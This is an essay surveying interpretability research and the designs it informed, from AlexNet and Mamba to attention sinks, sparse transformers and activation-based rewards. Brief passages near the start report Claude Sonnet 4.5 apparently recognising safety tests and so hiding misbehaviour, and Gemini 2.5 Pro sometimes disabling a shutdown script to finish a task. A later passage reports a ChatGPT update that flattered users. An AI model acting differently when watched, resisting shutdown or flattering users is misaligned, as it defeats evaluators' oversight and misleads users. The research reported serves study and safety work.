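In December 2025, one of the field's leading teams partly accepted the critics' view. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Robert Wiblin's interview with Nanda had already described the most ambitious version of that goal as "probably dead". The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors, and models often compensated when researchers removed a part. Long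 chains of reasoning and calls to other software also made the behaviour of current models harder to trace.

The team's leading example was a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour on the test had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at noticing when someone was testing it. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts, recorded the model's activations on each, and used the difference as a direction, v, for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted it as the model ran:

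new activations = old activations − α × v

Here α sets the strength of the change. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this simple subtraction. The researchers knew very little about how the model recognised tests, yet they could correct the measurement. Google DeepMind notes that the main difficulty with such a result is showing that the intervention removed the model's awareness of the test and did not cause the misbehaviour as a side effect.

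The team sometimes did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

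In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a larger goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging every method by whether it helps. A commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team concedes that the greatest discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. They regard ambitious work as one bet among several, but think most additional researchers should do something more practical.

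*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) made the opposite case the same month. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. One argument is close to Olah's point about bits of feedback. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, and each attempt tells them little. With a debugger, which lets them inspect the running program, they may suddenly see that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao's other argument applies the fourth premise of Olah's argument to methods for making AI safe. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't tell when the fix will stop working, while someone who knows why it works can expect at least some warning.

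Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every method still scores zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because the group trained its own models to be easier to read.

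One reply questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal for people. A model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question about it with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter asks how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more reliable than today's. For design, the two probably don't differ much. An engineer can improve an engine after learning where the heat goes, as Watt did, without accounting for every part.

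### Where the disagreement stood in late 2026

The debate was still unsettled in November 2026, when Barez and colleagues compared the pragmatic and ambitious programmes. They judged pragmatic work easier to apply to large models and quicker to produce useful results. They judged ambitious work harder for a model to deceive, but noted that its results still came mainly from small, controlled settings. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Another line of work, building networks to be readable from the start, draws on both programmes.

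Cammarata's essay that October gave the ambitious side new hope. The companion study simulated neurons from their descriptions, a test much like one Gao had proposed, but doing so harmed the model considerably.

Pragmatic methods had not clearly done better either. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents that investigate other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argued that judging interpretability against methods that never look inside a model rewards whatever wins the comparison, even if nobody learns anything from it. This is a real danger, though Google DeepMind's tasks can also test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a goal deliberately hidden in a model.

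By then, Anthropic's target year for reliably detecting most model problems was only weeks away, and Barez and colleagues wrote that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. Both programmes also concentrate on checking and correcting existing models. Gao's measures would not show whether reading a network had led anyone to a better design. Only a few of Google DeepMind's tasks come close to testing this, such as keeping a model from turning broadly harmful during further training without changing the training data.

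## Designs that changed because someone looked inside

In a handful of published cases, researchers looked inside a network and then changed its design, or changed the design first and looked inside to explain the result. These cases support the argument for deliberate design only if what the researchers saw inside led them to the change. It also matters whether they would have found the same change through a few ordinary experiments.

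### Smaller filters for AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest, begins by sliding 96 filters over a photograph. Each filter is a grid of weights that covers 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. A year later, Zeiler and Fergus looked at what the first two layers had learned.

The first layer's filters can be displayed directly as small pictures. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus chose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and passed it backwards through the same filters to the pixels. The resulting picture shows which pattern in a photograph caused the activation. In the fifth layer of their own network, the nine photographs that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

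The pictures showed two faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters detected mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second layer contained false patterns caused by aliasing, which happens when a network samples an image too sparsely. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the network samples every 4 pixels, the stripes appear to repeat every 20. Sampling every 2 pixels preserves their true spacing.

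Zeiler and Fergus therefore cut the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinct filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. Top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category is not in the network's top five, was 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet and 16.5% for the new network.

They saw the faults before they changed the design, and the faults pointed fairly directly to the change. But they also restored connections in layers three to five that Krizhevsky had left out to split the network across two graphics cards. The smaller stride also applies each filter at about four times as many positions, so the first layer does roughly 1.6 times as much arithmetic even with smaller filters. They did not report a test of the new filters alone, so nobody can say how much of the 1.6-point improvement came from fixing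 the faults.

Other methods gave gains of similar size or larger. Averaging the answers of five copies of the new network lowered its error from 16.5% to 15.3%, and enlarging the middle layers of a single copy lowered it to 16.0%. Zeiler and Fergus reached 14.8% on the contest's test set by combining six networks. Andrew Howard reached 13.5% with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the photographs). The 2013 contest winner, Zeiler's Clarifai entry, reached 11.7%.

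A search could have found the new settings, since filter size and stride are just two numbers. Trying four sizes with three strides would have taken 12 training runs of 12 days each, or nearly five months on one graphics card. Looking at one trained network probably saved most of that time, which is the kind of advantage we would expect if Olah's argument is right.

### Checkerboards in generated images

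Many images generated by neural networks around 2016 had a faint checkerboard pattern, most visible in strong colours. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to an operation called deconvolution. An image generator usually starts with a small, rough image and enlarges it in steps. Deconvolution enlarges an image by using each of its pixels to paint a square in the larger one.

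The squares can overlap unevenly. If each square is 3 pixels wide and the squares start 2 pixels apart, then along any row two squares cover every second pixel and only one covers the pixels in between. The same happens down each column, so a pixel can receive paint from one, two or four squares. A network could learn weights that cancel the difference, but networks rarely manage this completely. The pattern is clearer in strong colours because a layer can produce the average colour from its biases alone but needs more paint for colours further from the average.

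Choosing a square whose width is a multiple of the spacing makes the overlap even, but networks with even overlap often still learned weights that produced milder checkerboards. Odena and colleagues got better results by first enlarging the image, copying each pixel into a block, and then applying an ordinary layer of filters in a separate step. In one generator, deconvolution in the last two layers produced checkerboards at two scales. With deconvolution only in the last layer, checkerboards remained at one scale, and with none they disappeared.

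The pattern was visible even in an untrained generator with random weights. This is good evidence that the operation causes the pattern, and it means a designer can test a fix in seconds without training anything. The same fix worked in networks that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting.

Olah singled out this success in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. It is a good example of deliberate design, because the explanation came before the fix and correctly predicted its effect in several kinds of network. But the evidence came from the images and from counting overlaps in an operation that people had chosen. Nobody had to find out what any learned weight or activation stood for, so it is a poor example of reading a trained network.

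Odena and colleagues showed the improvement through example images but gave no benchmark scores, so it is hard to judge how large it was compared with other progress at the time. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, still uses the method, enlarging its internal images by copying values and then applying filters.

### From induction heads to Mamba

An attention layer compares every token with every earlier one, so the work of reading a text grows with the square of its length. A state-space layer avoids this cost by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state:

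new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state + D × input

Training sets the grids A, B, C and D. Until 2022, language models built from such layers did clearly worse than transformers. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to repeat whatever followed the marker the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

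Existing state-space layers did badly on these tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the layers lacked two abilities, remembering the token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three lists of numbers computed from each token. In the example, the short memory holds the previous token. When that token is "a", the first multiplication stores the current token, "2", in the long memory. When "a" appears again at the end, the second multiplication retrieves the "2". An induction head and its partner do the same job with attention.

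Fu and colleagues then trained language models of about 125 million parameters on web text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction test (%) | Recall test (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
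| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between the better of the older layers and attention. This is a large gain, about 4% of the loss, compared with 2.6% for Shazeer's best gate. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of this gap.

The tests are an imperfect guide to how well a model handles language, though. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but had better perplexity. A model with H3 in most layers and ordinary attention in two reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the pure transformer. The same mixture with Gated State Spaces in place of H3 reached 19.8, so once a model had two attention layers, H3 was only slightly better than Gated State Spaces.

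Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for H3. Fu and colleagues were motivated by the 2022 paper by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, but the recall test is much older. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, traces work on associative recall back to 1969, and researchers had been using synthetic versions to test recurrent networks since 2014. Fu and colleagues also describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, an approximation of attention that takes less computation. Research on the insides of transformers gave them a reason to think that an old test mattered for language, and an idea of how a network could pass it. But the fault itself showed up in test scores, without anyone looking inside the models that failed.

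Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) credit interpretability more explicitly in *Hyena Hierarchy*, describing their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They used the tests to identify three properties of attention worth copying: what it does to a text depends on the text itself, its number of weights doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can connect any two tokens. Their layer, Hyena, alternates long filters that span the whole text with multiplications by numbers computed from the input. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times faster than an optimized attention layer.

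Hyena also uses very short filters that mix each token with the few before it. In *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues compare these filters to an idea from induction-head research, that mixing each token with the previous one lets even a one-layer transformer form an induction head. They report that without such mixing, models that lack attention do worse on every task that requires learning from the text. But RWKV, another alternative to attention, had also used this kind of mixing, so Hyena's filters did not necessarily come from the induction-head research.

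The best-known design in this line is Mamba. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, motivate it with the induction test and with selective copying, in which a model must repeat certain tokens in order and ignore the filler between them. A state-space layer with fixed A and B treats every token the same way, so filler gradually erases what came before. Gu and Dao made B, C and the size of each update depend on the current token. With a state of one number, h, this becomes

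new h = (1 − g) × old h + g × x

where g is computed from the token. Suppose h starts at zero, the token to remember is 7, and two filler tokens with a value of 0 follow. If g is always 0.5, h goes to 3.5, then 1.75, then about 0.9. If g is 1 for the number and 0 for filler, h stays at 7.

Mamba solved both tests, even on sequences of more than a million tokens. A Mamba language model with 3 billion parameters did better than Pythia-7B, a transformer more than twice its size, and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Pythia was built for research on how models learn, so it is a fairly easy model to beat.

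Gu and Dao credit Olsson and colleagues with the idea that induction heads explain most in-context learning. But they also call selection "quite natural" and note that earlier models had used special cases of it. The main obstacle had been speed. When A and B are fixed, a computer can process a whole text at once as one long filter, but this shortcut fails when they depend on the token. Gu and Dao solved the problem with a new algorithm that makes better use of a graphics card's fast memory. Without it, a correct diagnosis of the older layers would not have produced a practical model, so interpretability deserves only part of the credit.

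This line of work has reached released models. Gated DeltaNet, which fills three of every four layers in Qwen3.5, began as an improvement on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. The fourth layer uses full attention, which makes sense because a fixed-size state cannot hold an arbitrarily long text for later copying. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) supports such mixtures with a proof that one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer can solve selective copying on every input. The proof uses hand-chosen weights, so it doesn't depend on reading a trained model. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turns small tests like selective copying into a general design procedure.

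### Why some of these designs fail at recall

Researchers developed H3, Hyena and Mamba using tests that scored only the models' answers. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined how each design performs recall. They trained small models on a much harder version of the recall test, with 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

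To find the mechanism, they replaced the relevant key in the text with a wrong one, which ruined the model's answer. They then restored the original activations at a single position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the right answer came back. If restoring the activations at the value's position was enough, the first layer had attached the key to its value, as in an induction circuit. If restoring them at the final query was enough, the first layer had fetched the answer on its own.

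| Architecture | Probability of the right answer (%) | With the wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Among the widest models, Based, which alternates short filters with linear attention, uses the same two-step method as the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet do nearly everything in one layer. The widest H3 model gave the right answer a probability of only 1% on this test. H3 had scored 99.8% on the original recall test, which guided its design, but that test used only ten symbols and sequences of 20 tokens, so it was too easy to show this weakness.

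Mamba's result also depended on a part that had received little attention, a short filter in each layer that normally spans four tokens. When Arora and colleagues reduced the filter to two tokens, Mamba could still learn the task, but with one token, or no filter, it failed completely. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to any extent, the first layer's filter carried information about each key forward to the next key, where the rest of the layer could use it. Selection was therefore not enough on this task without a component that mixes neighbouring tokens.

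This doesn't hold for every kind of recall. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart, which is closer to a sentence such as "John decided to have chicken". Mamba learned that task without its short filter, reaching 93.4% using a two-layer method like the transformer's.

The study shows where the failures occur more precisely than why. Hyena also has short filters and still did badly, so short filters alone are not enough. H3 had almost no working mechanism to find. Arora and colleagues also studied only small models and artificial tasks, and did not use their findings to build a better layer. A designer could still use these findings, for example by keeping the short filter when simplifying Mamba. Removing the filter and retraining would also have shown that it is important, but not what it does with the keys.

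### Attention sinks

To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores some numbers for every token it has read. An obvious way to save memory is to keep these numbers only for the most recent tokens, but researchers at MIT, Meta and Carnegie Mellon found that this makes chatbots fail in long conversations. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-13B on a book. When they kept the numbers for only the last 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to 5,158. When they kept those for the first four tokens and the last 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40.

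Maps of the model's attention offered an explanation. Beyond the first two layers, nearly every head gave a large share of its attention to the first few tokens, whatever they were. Replacing those tokens with line breaks had little effect on perplexity (5.60), so the model depended on their position rather than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks.

They trace sinks to softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores, s, into shares of attention:

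share for token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all tokens

The attention shares always add up to 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is useful. If the first of ten tokens has a score of 5 and the others 0, the first gets 94% of the attention and each of the others 0.6%. Dropping the first token from memory raises each remaining token's share to 11%, more than 17 times what it was, and the head adds a large amount of irrelevant information to the stream.

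The remedy was to keep the first four tokens permanently. It required no retraining, kept several families of models stable over 4 million tokens, and ran up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the recent text for each new token. It does not let a model use text that has left the window.

This is one of the clearest cases in which people looked inside a model before changing how it worked. The first clue was that perplexity rose exactly when the first tokens left memory, and someone might have tried keeping those tokens without looking further. But the attention maps showed why that would work and suggested how to design new models. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters from scratch, one of which had a learned token at the start of every text to serve as the sink. With only that token and the recent text in memory, its perplexity was 18.01. The ordinary model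 had a perplexity of 18.49 when it kept one initial token and needed at least two to reach 18.05. The new token made the model simpler to run but hardly improved its predictions.

Another remedy is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula. A head can then give nine useless tokens scores of −5, and their attention weights will total less than 0.06 instead of the usual 1, without a sink. Evan Miller had proposed this in 2023 after other researchers noticed extreme activations that made it hard to store models' numbers with fewer digits. In Xiao's small model, it helped less than the learned token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use a version in which each head learns its own value for the extra term.

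### Registers in vision models

Timothée Darcet and colleagues found a related fault in image models, also in 2023. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In DINOv2, a model from Meta, about 2% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens came mostly from plain background, such as sky. Probes showed that they held little information about their own patches and a lot about the whole image, as if the model had reused uninformative patches as scratch space.

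Darcet and colleagues therefore gave the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, and retrained it. The extreme vectors disappeared from the image patches. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. But a method that finds objects using the model's map of the image improved from about 35% to 55% on one benchmark, because the false bright spots were gone. Adding registers to OpenCLIP, another image model, made the same method slightly worse. Meta released versions of DINOv2 with registers and later built registers into DINOv3.

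This is probably the best case for inspection. Researchers measured activations, formed a hypothesis about what the model was using them for, and made a change based on it. The ordinary benchmark score barely changed, so a search guided by that score might easily have missed the idea.

### Gated attention

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) began instead with a practical question. Several new designs included gates, but nobody had tested whether the gates or the other changes made them work. One such design uses a gate to choose among several attention experts. They found that most of its gain remained with only one expert, when the gate had nothing to choose between.

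The Qwen team at Alibaba then compared about 30 ways of adding a gate to attention. Each gate multiplies some of the layer's numbers by values between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. The table gives results for models with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Change | Added weights (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
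| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate before tokens are combined | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| One gate value per head, after attention | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| One gate value per number, after attention | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |

Adding a single gate value per head, which took 1.6 million weights, improved the model more than adding 400 million weights of extra experts. The best version lowered the loss by about 2.5%, close to the gain from Shazeer's gates. In a smaller model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell only from 6.180 to 6.130, which lowered the loss by about 0.4%. The gate also made training more stable. In one comparison at a high learning rate, the ordinary model failed to train, while the gated model reached its best result.

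Qiu and colleagues looked for reasons only after they had found the best position for the gate. The first reason follows from the architecture alone. Attention multiplies each token by two grids of weights in a row, which could be replaced by a single grid unless there is a gate between them. They found the second reason by looking at activations. Most of the gate values were close to zero, so the gate could switch a head off without the head sending its attention to a sink. On average, the first token received 46.7% of the attention in the ordinary model and 4.8% in the gated one. The gated models also scored more than 10 points higher on a test with texts longer than those they had trained on.

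The attention maps therefore explain the gate, but a careful search found it. Alibaba used the gate in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025.

Removing sinks can make a model better or worse, depending on the method, so this does not show that sinks are harmful or that designers should simply remove them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks occur even in small models, but do not appear in models with up to 1 billion parameters if sigmoid attention replaces softmax. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, however, sigmoid attention did far worse than ordinary attention, while Softpick, another replacement designed to eliminate sinks, did slightly better. A designer who knew only that sinks were a fault would have had no reason to choose Softpick over sigmoid attention.

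## Networks built to be readable, and training guided by internal measurements

In the cases so far, researchers inspected a network and then designed or explained a better one. They can also use interpretability while building a network, either by restricting it so that training produces something people can read, or by measuring what it is learning and adjusting its training accordingly. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became easier to read by accident, but other researchers have made readability a goal from the start.

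### Where readability costs no accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that some American courts use.

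Rudin's case is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. Many different models fit such data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. A single pixel means very little, so an image model has to build its own features. Rudin thinks readable designs can work for images too, such as networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of known examples. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can generate conversation, so it is still an open question whether making language models readable would make them less capable.

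### Transformers with almost all their weights at zero

A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every entry in the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many entries. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

The researchers trained small transformers on Python code with the usual loss and the AdamW optimizer. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each grid of weights, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, if a grid contained 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and they kept two weights, 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They started training with all the weights in use and usually reduced the number gradually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest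 models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it when every other neuron and channel was held at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

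In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model chooses. This circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that these connections can do the task alone and that the model fails without them.

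A circuit for closing nested lists led to a more impressive test. The model has to produce two closing brackets if one list is inside another, and it estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the complete model, with nothing removed, to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading the sparse model had revealed a weakness in models not built to be readable.

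Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics cards multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the network larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020.

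They do not expect to build leading models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the cost "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train special models because the circuits are so clean. The team wants to study sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

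### Are the small circuits the real ones?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. But the circuit search could also find circuits that the model didn't use.

Drori tested the search on a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, but the search should not have found one at all.

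Another task was to predict the pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can do this by matching the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two methods agree whenever the names differ in gender, as they did in all the examples Drori used for the search. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero because they had captured the second method.

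Drori's search set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao's held them at their averages. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. These results cast doubt on the search, and therefore on the 16-fold figure, but they don't show that sparse training fails to make networks more readable. The nested-list result is better evidence that sparse training works, because it correctly predicted an error by the whole model.

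In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such places. They then tested the program on new text. By their strictest standard, this worked for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao's model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparse training clearly helped, although most of the remaining weights still had no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

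### Cheaper ways to build for readability

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted activations and left the weights dense. Each layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass anything on for a given token. They tested descriptions of the neurons much as Tigges and colleagues did, by having a language model use them to sort passages, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The language model was right 87% of the time with descriptions of their model's neurons, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons.

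From 35 training runs, they fitted a formula for the loss, where M is the width of the layer relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, a builder who cuts the active neurons from 64 to 8 can make up for it by making the layer about 2.3 times wider. This understates the full increase in width that sparsity requires, because 64 active neurons is already very few. The ordinary model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons as the sparse one. The sparse layer also has to calculate all its activations before it can pick the top eight. The formula may not hold for larger models, since these had only five layers and were trained on simple children's stories.

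The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from a company called Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts and trained the model to recognise them. A module near the end of the network then splits the score for each possible token into three parts:

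score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The split is exact, so a user can see how much each concept added to a word's score and can turn a concept up or down. The module makes up 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller paired runs, they found that adding the module had a small effect on how the loss fell as models grew, and they conclude that making a model readable does not hurt performance more as size increases. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the module made up as much as 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which probably made the improvement with size look too steep, as they acknowledge.

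Steerling is also readable in a narrower sense than Gao's models. By the company's measure, about 88% of the score passes through the concepts, but this includes some that nobody has labelled. The module shows which concepts led to a word, but the billions of weights that produced those concepts are ordinary dense ones.

Other researchers start from a finished model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse while trying to preserve its performance. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped only partly with the original ones, though more than chance would predict. The paper treats this as expected because the aim is to produce a simpler model, not to explain the original. An auditor of the original model would still have to study it directly.

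### Closing the loop

Goodfire's essay on intentional design compares ordinary training to a heater on a timer, because developers find out what a model has learned only after training it. The heater runs in an open loop, without measuring the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by using that measurement to control the heat. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites a ChatGPT update from April 2025 that made the chatbot flatter its users. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that the model felt "off", but the problem became clear only when users complained.

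To close the loop, developers would need to see what each piece of text is about to teach the model. Goodfire demonstrates this on a passage that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. It uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much a training step pushes on each feature:

push on feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the residual stream. The results include features for arithmetic, pirate speech, encouraging language, and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic features and reject the rest.

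Rejecting a feature is harder than finding it. If the developer deletes the pirate direction from each training step, the model eventually learns to represent pirate speech another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay includes no measurements for them. Goodfire also says its current techniques suit relatively simple behaviours.

### Rewarding a model with its own activations

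Goodfire's most detailed example is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which is about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. The researchers worked with Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. They had Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web, then used its verdicts to train small probes that predict from Gemma's activations whether a claim is false.

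When a probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then estimate whether the retraction or correction is good, and their score becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

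The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model alone, without monitoring or inserted corrections, accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing an answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The system also generated 32 candidates for each correction and used the probes to help choose one. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the original model, with no extra training.

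The trained model made almost the same number of factual claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more cautious. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did when the researchers asked it to grade its own work, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the activations hold information that the model can't express in words. This is plausible, but some of the advantage may come from training, because the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma was not. The final results were also scored with the same kind of Gemini check, although the researchers audited some of its verdicts by hand.

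### Changing activations during fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025 act on the activations directly. Goodfire lists both among the inspirations for its own work, but other groups developed them.

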